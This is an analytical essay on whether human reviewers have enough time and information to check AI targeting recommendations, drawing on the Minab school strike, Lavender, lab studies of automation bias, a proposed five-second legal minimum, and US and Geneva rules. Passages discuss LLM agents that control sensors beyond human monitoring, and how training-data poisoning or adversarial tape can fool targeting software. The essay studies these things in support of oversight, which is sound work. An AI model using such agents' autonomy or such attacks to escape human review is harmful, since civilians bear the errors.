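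According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US forces, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, while AI could reduce processes that took hours or days to seconds. CSET also says that US forces have for decades planned daily air sorties on a 72-hour cycle. Commanders have good reasons to shorten that cycle, since an opening attack works better if the enemy has no time to disperse or fire back. This is a reason to strike many targets at once, and staff can still review those targets beforehand.

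### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during morning lessons. Just Security reports that three US Navy Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the compound. After the first strike, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room, which the second missile hit directly. Counts of the dead vary. Common Dreams reports at least 175 people killed, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports an estimated 120 children killed.

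The building was once part of a neighbouring military base. It was fenced off from the base some time between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images show that the school later had its own public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink, according to The New York Times (2026). People briefed on the investigation's preliminary findings told the newspaper that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still labelled the building as military when it passed the data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Officers there reportedly prepared the coordinates without checking the label against current images.

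Later reports disagree about what went wrong next. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note and the databases did not exchange information. Just Security cites later reports that commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was out of date. Connecting the databases better might have saved the school if staff never saw the note. But if commanders saw a warning and went ahead, the reviewer had found the problem and lacked the power to stop the attack.

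AI's part in the strike is unclear. The title of Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives its sources' view, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot such as Anthropic's Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). But Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) lists over-reliance on AI among the causes reported in the press.

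The Pentagon began an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. Newsweek wrote that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

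Semafor's account suggests why more time alone might not have helped. Reviewers with only the old file would have had little reason to doubt that the building was military. They needed a recent satellite image to compare with an older one, or the public information showing a school there. Finding either probably takes minutes, so even a headquarters processing 1,000 targets a day could do it with enough reviewers. The school was also a fixed building, so staff had years to update its file.

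### Is the judgement already lost upstream?

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Russian news site Lenta.ru, summarising the article, gives the test as whether the person deciding has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice. This appears to be the hearing listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The listed witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none came from the Pentagon or Palantir.

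Some critics go further, arguing that more time for the final decision would not solve the problem. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways reject as flawed the presumption that such software preserves human judgement because it only shapes decisions to use force and doesn't carry them out. Davidovic (2026) makes the most detailed case in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, focusing on agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Such an agent would plan its own steps, direct sensors and combine their data.

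Davidovic starts from a modest requirement, that human judgement should be a main part of the explanation for why an attack hit one target and not another. Much of that explanation lies in how someone combined and interpreted the data. An agent doing this work would decide which sensor to trust, whether to collect more evidence and when to ask a person. It would also break a commander's instruction into smaller goals and reorder them as events changed. The person who later approved the target would be approving an interpretation that no human had made.

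A radar might report a vehicle moving at 45 mph while a camera reports one at 38 mph. Davidovic describes an agent recognising these as the same vehicle, seen from different angles and with different delays. If they were two vehicles, a truck and an ambulance behind it, the approver would see only one symbol on the map and could not discover the ambulance even by studying that symbol for ten minutes.

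Davidovic argues that people could not monitor the agent without help from another AI system, because the agent would process too much too quickly. Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have got with such agents, and doesn't claim that all targeting software works this way. Lavender, as Abraham describes it, produced ratings and did not direct sensors.

Judgement can fail before the final review even without an AI agent. In the Minab strike, people attached the wrong label to the school and failed to update it. A final reviewer can sometimes catch such an error, as satellite images contradicted the label. The Lavender officers could also have exercised some judgement by reading the intelligence behind a rating, if the army had given them the time and required it. So the argument is too strong if it means that every later review is useless. A reviewer needs evidence that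 doesn't depend on the software's conclusion, which the crew that fired on the Tornado also lacked.

Davidovic's argument is hardest to answer when the software selects what to collect. If an agent sends the only available drone to another street, the reviewer has no picture of the street in question. The reviewer would need to know what the software had left unobserved and have the authority to send the drone back.

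Commanders also relied on other people's interpretations before AI. In 2003, the commander of a 2,000-person targeting cell could not have examined all the raw intelligence, but an analyst had usually looked at it, and the commander could phone that analyst to ask how sure they were. Some of the staff whom Maven made unnecessary only moved data around, but others might have noticed details such as a playground.

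An army can restore some human review earlier in the process. For fixed targets, an analyst can re-examine each file at regular intervals, and the army can block any strike based on an image older than a set age. For a list like Lavender's, staff could investigate a random sample before anyone uses it. At four hours per name, 20 analysts could examine 200 names in a 40-hour week. If they found 20 errors, the list's true error rate would probably be between 6% and 15%. A commander could then raise the threshold or refuse to use the list. But the sample would not identify the other men marked by mistake. To find them before a strike, someone would still have to read each file and have more than 20 seconds to do it.

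## Experiments on how long people need to check a machine's recommendation

A reviewer with a full file and plenty of time can still approve the wrong target, and one with ten seconds sometimes spots a mistake. How often either happens in war is seldom known, because armies rarely publish how long reviewers looked. In a laboratory, psychologists can measure how often people catch mistakes, because they set the viewing time and know which answers are wrong.

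The experiments in this section measure how quickly people respond, how quickly they understand a scene, and how often they reject bad advice. Doing well on one doesn't guarantee doing well on the others. In driving simulators, people in self-driving cars look up about half a second after an alarm and have their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, but they may not yet know what is on the road.

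### How long it takes to understand a scene

*How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) mainly measured the first part of situation awareness, perceiving what is present.

Thirty-four people, mostly young men at an engineering university, watched 24 animated clips of a three-lane motorway from the driver's seat. Four or six other cars were nearby, some visible only in the mirrors. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. When the screen went black, participants had unlimited time to place the cars on a map of the road and mark each as slower than their own car, faster, or the same speed.

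Participants became more accurate about the number of cars with viewing times up to about 7 seconds, and about the cars' positions up to about 12 seconds. Their judgments of speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds, the length of the longest clip. Eye tracking suggests this is because a person has to find a car before they can see how fast it is moving. Participants first glanced around the mirrors to find the cars, and later spent more of their time watching the road ahead.

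Participants who said the clips were too short did not score significantly worse than the rest. Their sense of whether they had enough time was therefore a poor guide to their performance, and an operator's assurance that ten seconds was enough is weak evidence that it was.

An air-defence display can make part of this task easier by giving a track's speed and heading as numbers, so the operator does not have to spend 20 seconds estimating them. A drone pilot watching video has to judge movement by eye, as the drivers did.

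In other ways the reviewer's job is harder. The participants stared at a cross for five seconds before each clip, had nothing else to do and knew that a test was coming. Lu and colleagues warn that real drivers may need longer. A Patriot crew that has watched an empty screen for hours is in an even worse position. The participants also didn't have to identify whose car they were seeing, while an air-defence operator has to tell a missile from a returning jet, and the evidence may not be on the screen.

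Other driving studies give similar times. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds. Drivers needed at least 8 seconds to match people who had been driving all along at detecting a hidden pedestrian hazard. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) estimated that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness. The times drivers needed are all longer than the five-second legal minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes for lethal decisions. But the 2017 study also found that heavier traffic was harder to reproduce, and it did not recommend one figure for every situation.

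Experts can be much faster with familiar images. Lu and colleagues cite a 1988 experiment in which radiologists who saw an X-ray for a quarter of a second detected 70% of obvious cancers and 30% of subtle ones. With unlimited time, they detected 98% and 74%. The extra time helped most with the subtle cancers. By analogy, a trained analyst might recognise a tank in an open field at a glance, but need much longer for a van that could be military or civilian.

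### Following random advice about whether to kill

People who understand a scene may still defer to a machine that disagrees with them. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested this with a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each. Every image was marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which one it had carried.

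After the participant answered, a robot said whether it agreed. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had said beforehand that it could make mistakes. Its advice was worthless, because it disagreed in half of the rounds whether or not the participant was right.

| | Laboratory, 135 students | Online, 423 adults |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
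| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After a disagreement, the online participants' answers were less accurate than chance. The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than a projected one, and participants still changed 65.1% of their answers when a plain machine displayed its assessment in a text box. They were somewhat more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so the prospect of killing made them more careful.

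The experiment shows little about time pressure, because participants could look at the final image for as long as they wanted. That image no longer showed the symbol, so looking longer could not settle the question, just as rereading the old file would not have revealed the school in Minab. Participants also received no feedback on their accuracy, and such feedback might have taught them to ignore the robot. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that the task does not resemble real military target identification.

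A 2025 field study, *Robots in the moral loop*, found more scepticism about AI advice on ethical military decisions. Participants often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and nobody advised by the robot mentioned following it blindly. But people may follow advice more than they admit. They may also trust a machine more to remember images than to make moral judgements. Holbrook's online participants rated the robots as better than themselves at the identification task.

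### Advice that people could check

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, each person had ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a limit of either 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which could be right or wrong, and the participant could change their answer.

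Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. The paper's explanation for the peak is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. People with a perfect practice score changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong. Some of this difference is sensible, since people who are bad at identifying aircraft have good reason to listen to advice.

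These figures cannot show whether ten seconds is long enough for a review, because the limit applied to the first identification and the paper gives none for reconsidering it. People switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of having three fewer seconds is unclear.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the advice against the visible features, the predicted chance of switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

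Both rates are far below those in the robot experiment, probably in part because participants could still check the evidence. But the rates appear to include rounds in which the participant's first answer already matched the AI's wrong one, so the participant had no reason to switch. If so, people who started with the right answer gave it up at higher rates than these.

Military education may explain the cadets' advantage, but they also took the test three years later, when AI tools were much more familiar, and scored 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores and AI background, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training caused the advantage.

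The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment, advice with that description was no more likely to be right. An officer who trusts a system because of its test record needs that record to be accurate and to cover conditions like those in the engagement.

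Experiments on individuals also do not measure the effect of orders from above. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation instructs staff in its procedures to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation rather than from an operator's bias. They argue similarly that early reports about Lavender, which said Israeli officers had only seconds to decide, were probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

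*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) recorded people's brain signals while an AI gave them false advice in a virtual-reality drone task. Those who resisted the advice showed a strong signal over the front of the brain as they pressed the button, while those who followed it showed a much weaker one. The paper concludes that the followers failed to register a conflict rather than miscalculated, since signals from visual areas still reflected the right answer. The weaker signal may accompany the decision to follow false advice without causing it. But if the paper is right, some operators see the target correctly but still approve the wrong recommendation, and a longer look would not necessarily help them.

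### An accurate display that is ten seconds late

Better information can help someone who has to decide quickly, as long as it is current. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) describes a simulation in which 24 people played an infantry soldier and were told to shoot only at enemies. In some rounds they had a rifle-mounted device that lit up when they pointed it at a friend, and in others they had a hand-held display of friendly positions. Both aids reduced the number of friends they shot, and neither was clearly better.

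In a second experiment, also with 24 people, the display showed where friendly soldiers had been ten seconds earlier. A soldier walking at 1.5 metres a second would be 15 metres from the position shown. Participants still shot about as many enemies, but they shot more friends and became more willing to fire.

Warning the participants about the delay did not solve the problem. Similarly, on Gettysburg, a warning about the faulty IFF equipment would not have let the new watch identify which contact was a jet.

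### How many wrong attacks get through

None of these experiments measures how often a real targeting team catches errors, so the figures below are invented. They assume that every approved recommendation leads to an attack:

> wrong attacks = recommendations × share that are wrong × (1 − share of errors caught)

If software makes 1,000 recommendations and 5% are wrong, then without review those 50 errors would lead to wrong attacks. Reviewers who catch 30% of the errors would stop 15 and miss 35.

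Reviewers also reject some of the 950 correct recommendations.

| Errors caught | Correct ones rejected | Wrong attacks | Correct attacks lost | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 30% | 2% | 35 | 19 | 3.6% |
| 30% | 10% | 35 | 95 | 3.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 35 | 285 | 5.0% |
| 60% | 10% | 20 | 95 | 2.3% |

The reviewer in the fourth row does no better than someone who rejects 30% of the list at random. This reviewer prevents 15 wrong attacks, but the remaining attacks are no more accurate than before. A catch rate therefore means little unless the army also reports how many correct recommendations its reviewers reject.

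A rejection can send a file for a second look instead of cancelling the attack. At ten minutes per file, second looks would take less than six hours for the 34 rejected files in the second row and more than 18 hours for the 110 in the third. A commander who sees that 95 of those 110 recommendations were correct may press the reviewers to object less often, even though they stopped as many wrong attacks as the reviewers in the second row.

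People may die if a defender wrongly rejects a machine's warning about an incoming drone or its warning not to fire. As an example of the second error, Kahn and colleagues cite USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

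Better software reduces the number of errors that reviewers have to catch. If only 2.5% of recommendations were wrong and reviewers still caught 30% of the errors, 17.5 wrong attacks would get through on average. With the original software, reviewers would have to catch 65% to do as well. People tend to check less when a machine is consistently accurate, according to a 2016 research review that Kahn and colleagues cite. But even if reviewers stopped catching anything, the better software would let 25 wrong attacks through, compared with 35 when reviewers catch 30% of the original software's errors.

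The reviewer's influence can be small even when the rules give them the final decision. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses information theory to estimate how much a person contributes to the outcome, compared with the machine. Douer and Meyer find that the person's share is often low, even when they perform major functions, and call broad policies of keeping a human in the loop misleading. The model does not include time, so it cannot show how many seconds a reviewer needs. But it helps explain why more seconds may change nothing, for example if all the reviewer's information comes from the system under review.

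In a drone experiment, *Don't blame me* (2026), participants watched ten more seconds of video after an alarm and then had up to seven seconds to choose one of the available actions or reject them all. In the last round, every action led to a crash, although some looked plausible. The experimenters then asked participants about moral responsibility.

### What helps besides more time

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. This might help, but their participants answered before the robot did and still deferred to it most of the time when it disagreed. A first answer is easier to defend when the evidence is still on the screen. Software could store the reviewer's first answer, which would give an army a record of disagreements, and send the case to a second person whenever that answer differs from the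 recommendation.

A short delay might serve the same purpose. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) compares two AI assistants in a virtual-reality drone task. One gives an instant cue that is right 78% of the time. The other is right 90% of the time but takes roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds, which gives its user a moment to form an opinion first. A delay of 1.6 seconds hardly matters to an operator with 88 seconds, but it uses up about a sixth of the ten seconds available against a jet-powered Shahed.

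Deciding before seeing the machine's recommendation may work less well for someone who has used the same software for months. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the experimenters took it away. If targeting staff learn in the same way, their first answer may already reflect the software's biases. They would need regular practice without the software, on cases with known answers.

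The display should also help the reviewer check a recommendation. In a 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs encouraged people to verify the machine's output independently, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. If the recommended target is a building, a recent, dated satellite image would probably be more useful than a paragraph explaining why the software considers the building military.

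Giving each person fewer cases also helps, because checking takes time even when the evidence is good. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) tested 18 people in two-minute rounds. A simple model in which each case takes 12 seconds matched their results fairly well. At that speed, a person can finish ten cases in a round, so with 20 cases, half would get no proper check. An operator working at the same speed could check only seven of the 12 Shaheds in the earlier 88-second example.

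Operators' own estimates of how much they can handle are not a reliable way to set the limit. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), people thought they could manage an average of 7.54 drones with a software adviser and 6.83 without it. Those numbers measure confidence, and the drivers' sense of having enough time did not match their scores. The operators also preferred to handle the alerts that the adviser listed, but the list took a few seconds to update, so a new and urgent alert could wait while they worked through the old ones.

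An army could measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting wrong recommendations in an exercise. If they caught 30 out of 100, their true catch rate would probably be between 22% and 40%. At a natural error rate of 5%, the exercise would need about 2,000 recommendations to include 100 wrong ones. A shorter list with a higher error rate would save time, but reviewers who keep finding mistakes are likely to look harder and would probably catch a larger share than they would in a war.

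## The proposed five-second minimum and the rules now in force

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the US policy group, has used two of these experiments, the 2017 driving study and the one with the out-of-date display, to support a proposed law. In April 2026 it urged Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to attack and the attack itself. A commander could waive the rule if a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive weapons that must fire without delay would be exempt.

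A companion article, ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, opens with an invented example. An intelligence officer on a destroyer in the South China Sea gets a software alert, with a confidence score of 94%, that a fast attack craft is closing on an aircraft carrier. She has time to read the score but not to ask whether the radio signal and satellite image the software combined came from the same vessel, and she authorises the strike.

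### Where the five seconds comes from

Five seconds lies between two limits. The lower limit comes from the driving study, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) reads as showing that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal situation awareness and keep improving until about seven, after which extra time helps less and less. The upper limit, given in the ARI article, comes from the combat experiment, where a ten-second delay in position updates made people worse at telling friend from enemy.

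Neither study supports the five-second figure very well. None of the drivers watched a five-second clip, and their sense of the other cars' positions and speeds kept improving well past seven seconds.

The ten-second delay in the combat experiment was in the display, and nobody had to wait that long before deciding. Someone who waits in front of a live display gets newer information, so the result is little guide to the effect of a mandatory pause. It would be relevant if the display froze during the pause. In five seconds a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres, and a weapon aimed at its old position would miss it or hit something else. A law requiring a pause would therefore also need to require the system to keep tracking the target and to withdraw its recommendation if the track changed.

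The group also relies on the Tornado shootdown. It says the Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire, but the British inquiry found they had about a minute.

The paper defends five seconds as a deliberately low minimum. The armed forces could still require more time where there are many civilians or the target is especially hard to identify. This is reasonable, since a legal minimum doesn't have to be the ideal time, but the case for five seconds over four or eight is weak.

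### Which attacks the rule would have changed

The table applies the rule to cases from earlier sections, as if it had bound the armed forces involved.

| Case | Time the person had | Effect of a five-second minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | About one minute | Little, unless the crew fired almost at once |
| F/A-18, 2003 | None once the launchers were ready | Possibly a chance to stop the launch, if the rule covered missile defence |
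| Jet-powered Shahed (illustrative) | 10 seconds | None if exempt; otherwise half the time must pass before firing |
| Lavender, by one officer's account | About 20 seconds | None |
| Drones near Chasiv Yar | Nobody reviewed the targets | No mission without a waiver |

A legal minimum for review doesn't give a crew more time before an incoming weapon arrives. A Ukrainian gun crew with six seconds to react would have one second left to fire. An operator who was sure about a jet-powered Shahed after two seconds would have to wait three more, while it flew another 460 metres.

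The Tornado shootdown is the strongest argument for delay in general, because British investigators thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. But the inquiry's public summary doesn't show that five seconds would have been enough, or that the crew fired sooner than that.

The rule might have done more for the F/A-18. Five seconds is very little time to examine a target, but it can be enough to correct a misunderstanding about what the machine is about to do. The tactical director didn't know that his order to bring the launchers to ready would fire a missile. To stop the launch, he needed only to learn that it was coming, not to judge the track. He could have learned that from a five-second countdown on his screen and stopped the launch, if he was looking at the screen and had a way to cancel.

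The rule would most affect weapons that nobody supervises. Nobody can review a target for five seconds if the drone has no radio link, so the rule would forbid missions like the one near Chasiv Yar unless a commander waived it. Americans for Responsible Innovation intends this effect. The rule would make semi-autonomous operation the legal default, and anyone who wanted to remove human review would have to justify it. This is the strongest part of the proposal, but Congress could get the same result without a minimum time by requiring a person to approve each target.

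Congress would also have to settle what happens if the operator does nothing. The paper describes a system that waits for approval, which keeps a human in the loop. The proposal in the ARI article requires only that five seconds "elapse" between the recommendation and the engagement. A weapon that fired on its own after a five-second countdown could meet that wording with a human only on the loop.

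### What the exemptions and waivers remove

The article's clearest exemptions are for weapons that stop munitions already in flight. Trophy and Iron Fist protect vehicles by destroying incoming rockets and anti-tank missiles within milliseconds. Other systems shoot down artillery shells and mortar rounds within seconds of radar detection. Nobody could review these engagements in time, and the munitions carry no crew, so exempting them does little harm.

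The ARI article would keep the five seconds for attacks on "people or platforms", but a machine or its crew can mistake a platform for a missile. In both Patriot shootdowns, and on Gettysburg, people believed they were firing at a missile. If the exemption depended on what the target appeared to be, a friendly jet mistaken for a missile would lose the protection of the pause.

The exemption could depend on the weapon instead. Congress would then have to decide whether to exempt all of Patriot, which can also engage aircraft. According to the article, Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system already leave supervisors a window in the "low single-digit seconds". That is presumably less than five seconds, so both would need an exemption or a slower setting. A narrower rule might exempt only weapons like Trophy, which intercept a rocket close to the vehicle they protect, and leave longer-range air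 defence to a separate rule about identification.

Waivers could remove the five-second minimum from much of what the exemptions leave covered. Americans for Responsible Innovation compares notifying Congress of a waiver with existing arrangements for cyber operations and covert action. Notification doesn't give Congress a veto, and the proposal sets no limit on how long a waiver could last. In a war like Ukraine's, where jamming is constant, a commander could justify one for almost any drone unit near the front. The group recognises that lost communications are the best reason for autonomy but also leave nobody able to stop a mistake.

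### Whether the pause becomes a review

If software recommends attacks on 12 targets at once, all 12 five-second windows end together, and an operator who divides the time equally spends about 0.4 seconds on each. To prevent this, the law would have to require five seconds of one person's attention for each target, rather than only requiring that five seconds pass.

Even that stricter rule would be easy to meet. The US selected more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war on Iran, and one person could review 1,000 targets for five seconds each in 83 minutes. Two reviewers could keep up with the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender took four times the proposed minimum.

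The five-second minimum wouldn't help the hypothetical officer on the destroyer much either. In five seconds she could read the score twice, but to determine whether the signal and the image came from the same vessel, she would need the raw data, or a colleague who has seen it, and probably several minutes.

Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that operators need more than time. They also need training, displays that show why the machine made its recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it. The group argues that none of this can help if operators have too little time to think. That is true when they have half a second, but in most of the failures described so far, the person had more than five seconds and lacked something else, such as a warning about faulty equipment or the file on the person named.

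The paper's second recommendation deals with that problem more directly. Before the Pentagon awarded a contract, the supplier would have to show that its software was reliable and deliver a standard document called a model card. The card would list the software's training data, the gaps in that data, known failures, and the uses for which the software had not been certified.

Maven shows why such a document would help. According to the paper, its image recognition was trained on pictures of the Middle East and Afghanistan and did not work well when the US tried to monitor refugees in Ukraine after Russia invaded. Developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. An operator could not have discovered this limitation in five seconds but could have read about it on the card months earlier, and the Patriot crews needed the same kind of warning.

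### What an enemy would gain

The ARI article acknowledges that a five-second pause will be a disadvantage if China or Russia fields weapons that attack at machine speed. But it argues that US forces already operate with delays, because data often reaches them late and jamming slows it further.

The size of the disadvantage depends on the fight. Some Russian artillery crews need up to three minutes to target a position after spotting it, and five seconds is less than 3% of three minutes. The delay hardly matters when the target is a parked vehicle. But two armed drones flying at each other, each at 20 metres a second, close 200 metres in five seconds, so the side that has to wait would probably lose. Congress could exempt attacks on drones without putting many people at risk if the software rarely mistakes a crewed aircraft for a drone.

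Keeping a person in the decision need not slow a weapon much, because the person only has to authorise the target. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who points out that homing missiles already steer themselves after launch.

A pause could also protect against some kinds of enemy action. Researchers have put strips of tape on a stop sign so that image-recognition software read it as a speed limit sign. A person looking at the sign would see the trick at once, so five seconds might be plenty. Enemy tampering with the software's training data would be much harder to notice, because the system would then give the wrong label with its usual confidence. The operator could catch the error only by looking at the image itself, and only if it was clear enough to show that the label was wrong.

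### What the Pentagon's directive requires

US forces have no such minimum today. The current version of Directive 3000.09, which has governed autonomy in American weapons since January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't specify how many seconds they must have.

Two of its provisions do concern time. One requires a weapon to finish within the intended time and area, or else break off or request operator input. This limits how long the weapon may act but sets no minimum time for a commander to think about the mission. The other exempts operator-supervised defences against time-critical or saturation attacks from the extra senior review.

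The second provision removes a step in the approval of the weapon, years before anyone uses it. The general requirement for human judgment still applies, even when time is short. If an attack leaves ten seconds, the appropriate judgment may be a commander's earlier decision to switch on the automatic mode. The provision covers only weapons that target objects, but this limit protects people only while the system identifies the objects correctly. The Patriot batteries that killed the F/A-18's pilot, for example, were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles.

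The vague wording is useful because the same phrase has to cover both a gun that stops an incoming missile and a planned strike on a building, and no single number would suit both. But almost any practice can be described as compliant. The ARI article objects that an operator who approves a recommendation after scanning it would satisfy the directive, and that a system that acts with no approval at all might too. ARI is a policy group arguing for a new law, so it has reason to read the directive pessimistically, but the word "appropriate" doesn't rule out either example.

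### What the Senate committee approved

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added a longer version of the requirement to its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US defence policy. The Arms Control Association reports that the text largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

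The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment." It requires supervision, a way to intervene, adequate monitoring data, a way to take manual control if something fails, and records of the data and logic that the system used to select targets.

Depending on how lawyers read it, the duty to provide a way to intervene could be stricter than a five-second pause. The operator of an FPV drone with terminal guidance can intervene until jamming cuts the link. The Pentagon could argue that fitting the drone with a link was enough to meet the duty. A critic could argue that a link that usually fails in the last 15 seconds does not provide a way to intervene during that time.

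The records would be useful after an accident, as would the register of failures and near misses that the draft would also create. Accident reports can't show how often operators catch a machine's errors, because nobody investigates an attack that didn't happen. If the register included every wrong recommendation that a person stopped, it would help establish how often this happens and show whether reviewers with 30 seconds stopped more errors than reviewers with ten.

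The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, and recommends a new command for robotics and autonomous systems. But it would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The office that would have to test whether covered weapons work in realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, so the testing requirement could be weaker in practice than it looks.

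The Arms Control Association's account in its July/August 2026 issue describes a committee draft, which is not binding until both houses of Congress pass the same text and the president signs it.

### The decision in Geneva

The 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. On 21 November 2026 they gave a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, with work starting in 2027. They put off deciding whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, but opposition from the US, Russia and others prevented a mandate for one.

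The experts start from a report they adopted by consensus on 4 September. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and other technology that work together and are "capable" of finding, choosing and attacking a target, with fatal results, without a human operator intervening. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari points out that "capable", read literally, could cover parts of a wider network of sensors and software simply because they can contribute to such an attack.

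By the same reading, an interceptor with a choice of modes would count as autonomous even if its crew approved every shot. Lavender would probably not count if people approved every strike and flew every aircraft. The Geneva talks may therefore produce rules for weapons that nobody reviews, but not for the twenty-second reviews of Lavender's list.

### What the drafts say about control and duration

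None of the drafts specifies how many seconds a review must last; they concentrate on limits set before launch. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), asked states to restrict the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system could carry out autonomously. "Duration" here means how long the weapon operates, so a commander could spend two seconds deciding to limit a search to 15 minutes and still comply with that restriction.

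That draft also called for a way for people to deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner", a mechanism for the weapon to destroy or disable itself, or both. A drone with no radio link could meet this with a timer. The draft came closest to addressing the quality of review in another passage, which called on states to reduce automation bias as far as possible and to provide displays that operators can understand.

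A list in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows that most of this was still in the text at the start of the final session. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, then proposed changes to win over the doubters. One replaced "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". Another dropped the limit on the number of attacks, which Norway, Nigeria and the Red Cross wanted back. Norway argued that a weapon's actions stay closer to what the commander intended if it has to stop after a set number of attacks and wait for new authorisation.

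Ireland proposed that people should keep the ability to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records Singapore's objection that threats in air defence arrive within seconds and that a person is unlikely to have the mental capacity to intervene meaningfully in that time.

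Norway replied that the proposal didn't require constant direct control. If the law requires a judgment at some point, people must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point. This answers much of Singapore's concern. A commander can authorize interceptors in advance to fire automatically for two hours, without anyone approving each shot. But if a friendly helicopter takes off during that time, someone must be able to switch off the automatic mode.

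Pakistan made the related point that, under one version of the text, a commander could meet the requirement by concluding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if no one could restrain the weapon afterwards. The delegate distinguished the commander's care from the capacity to act. The crew of a drone that has lost its link, for example, may have been very careful but still be unable to stop it.

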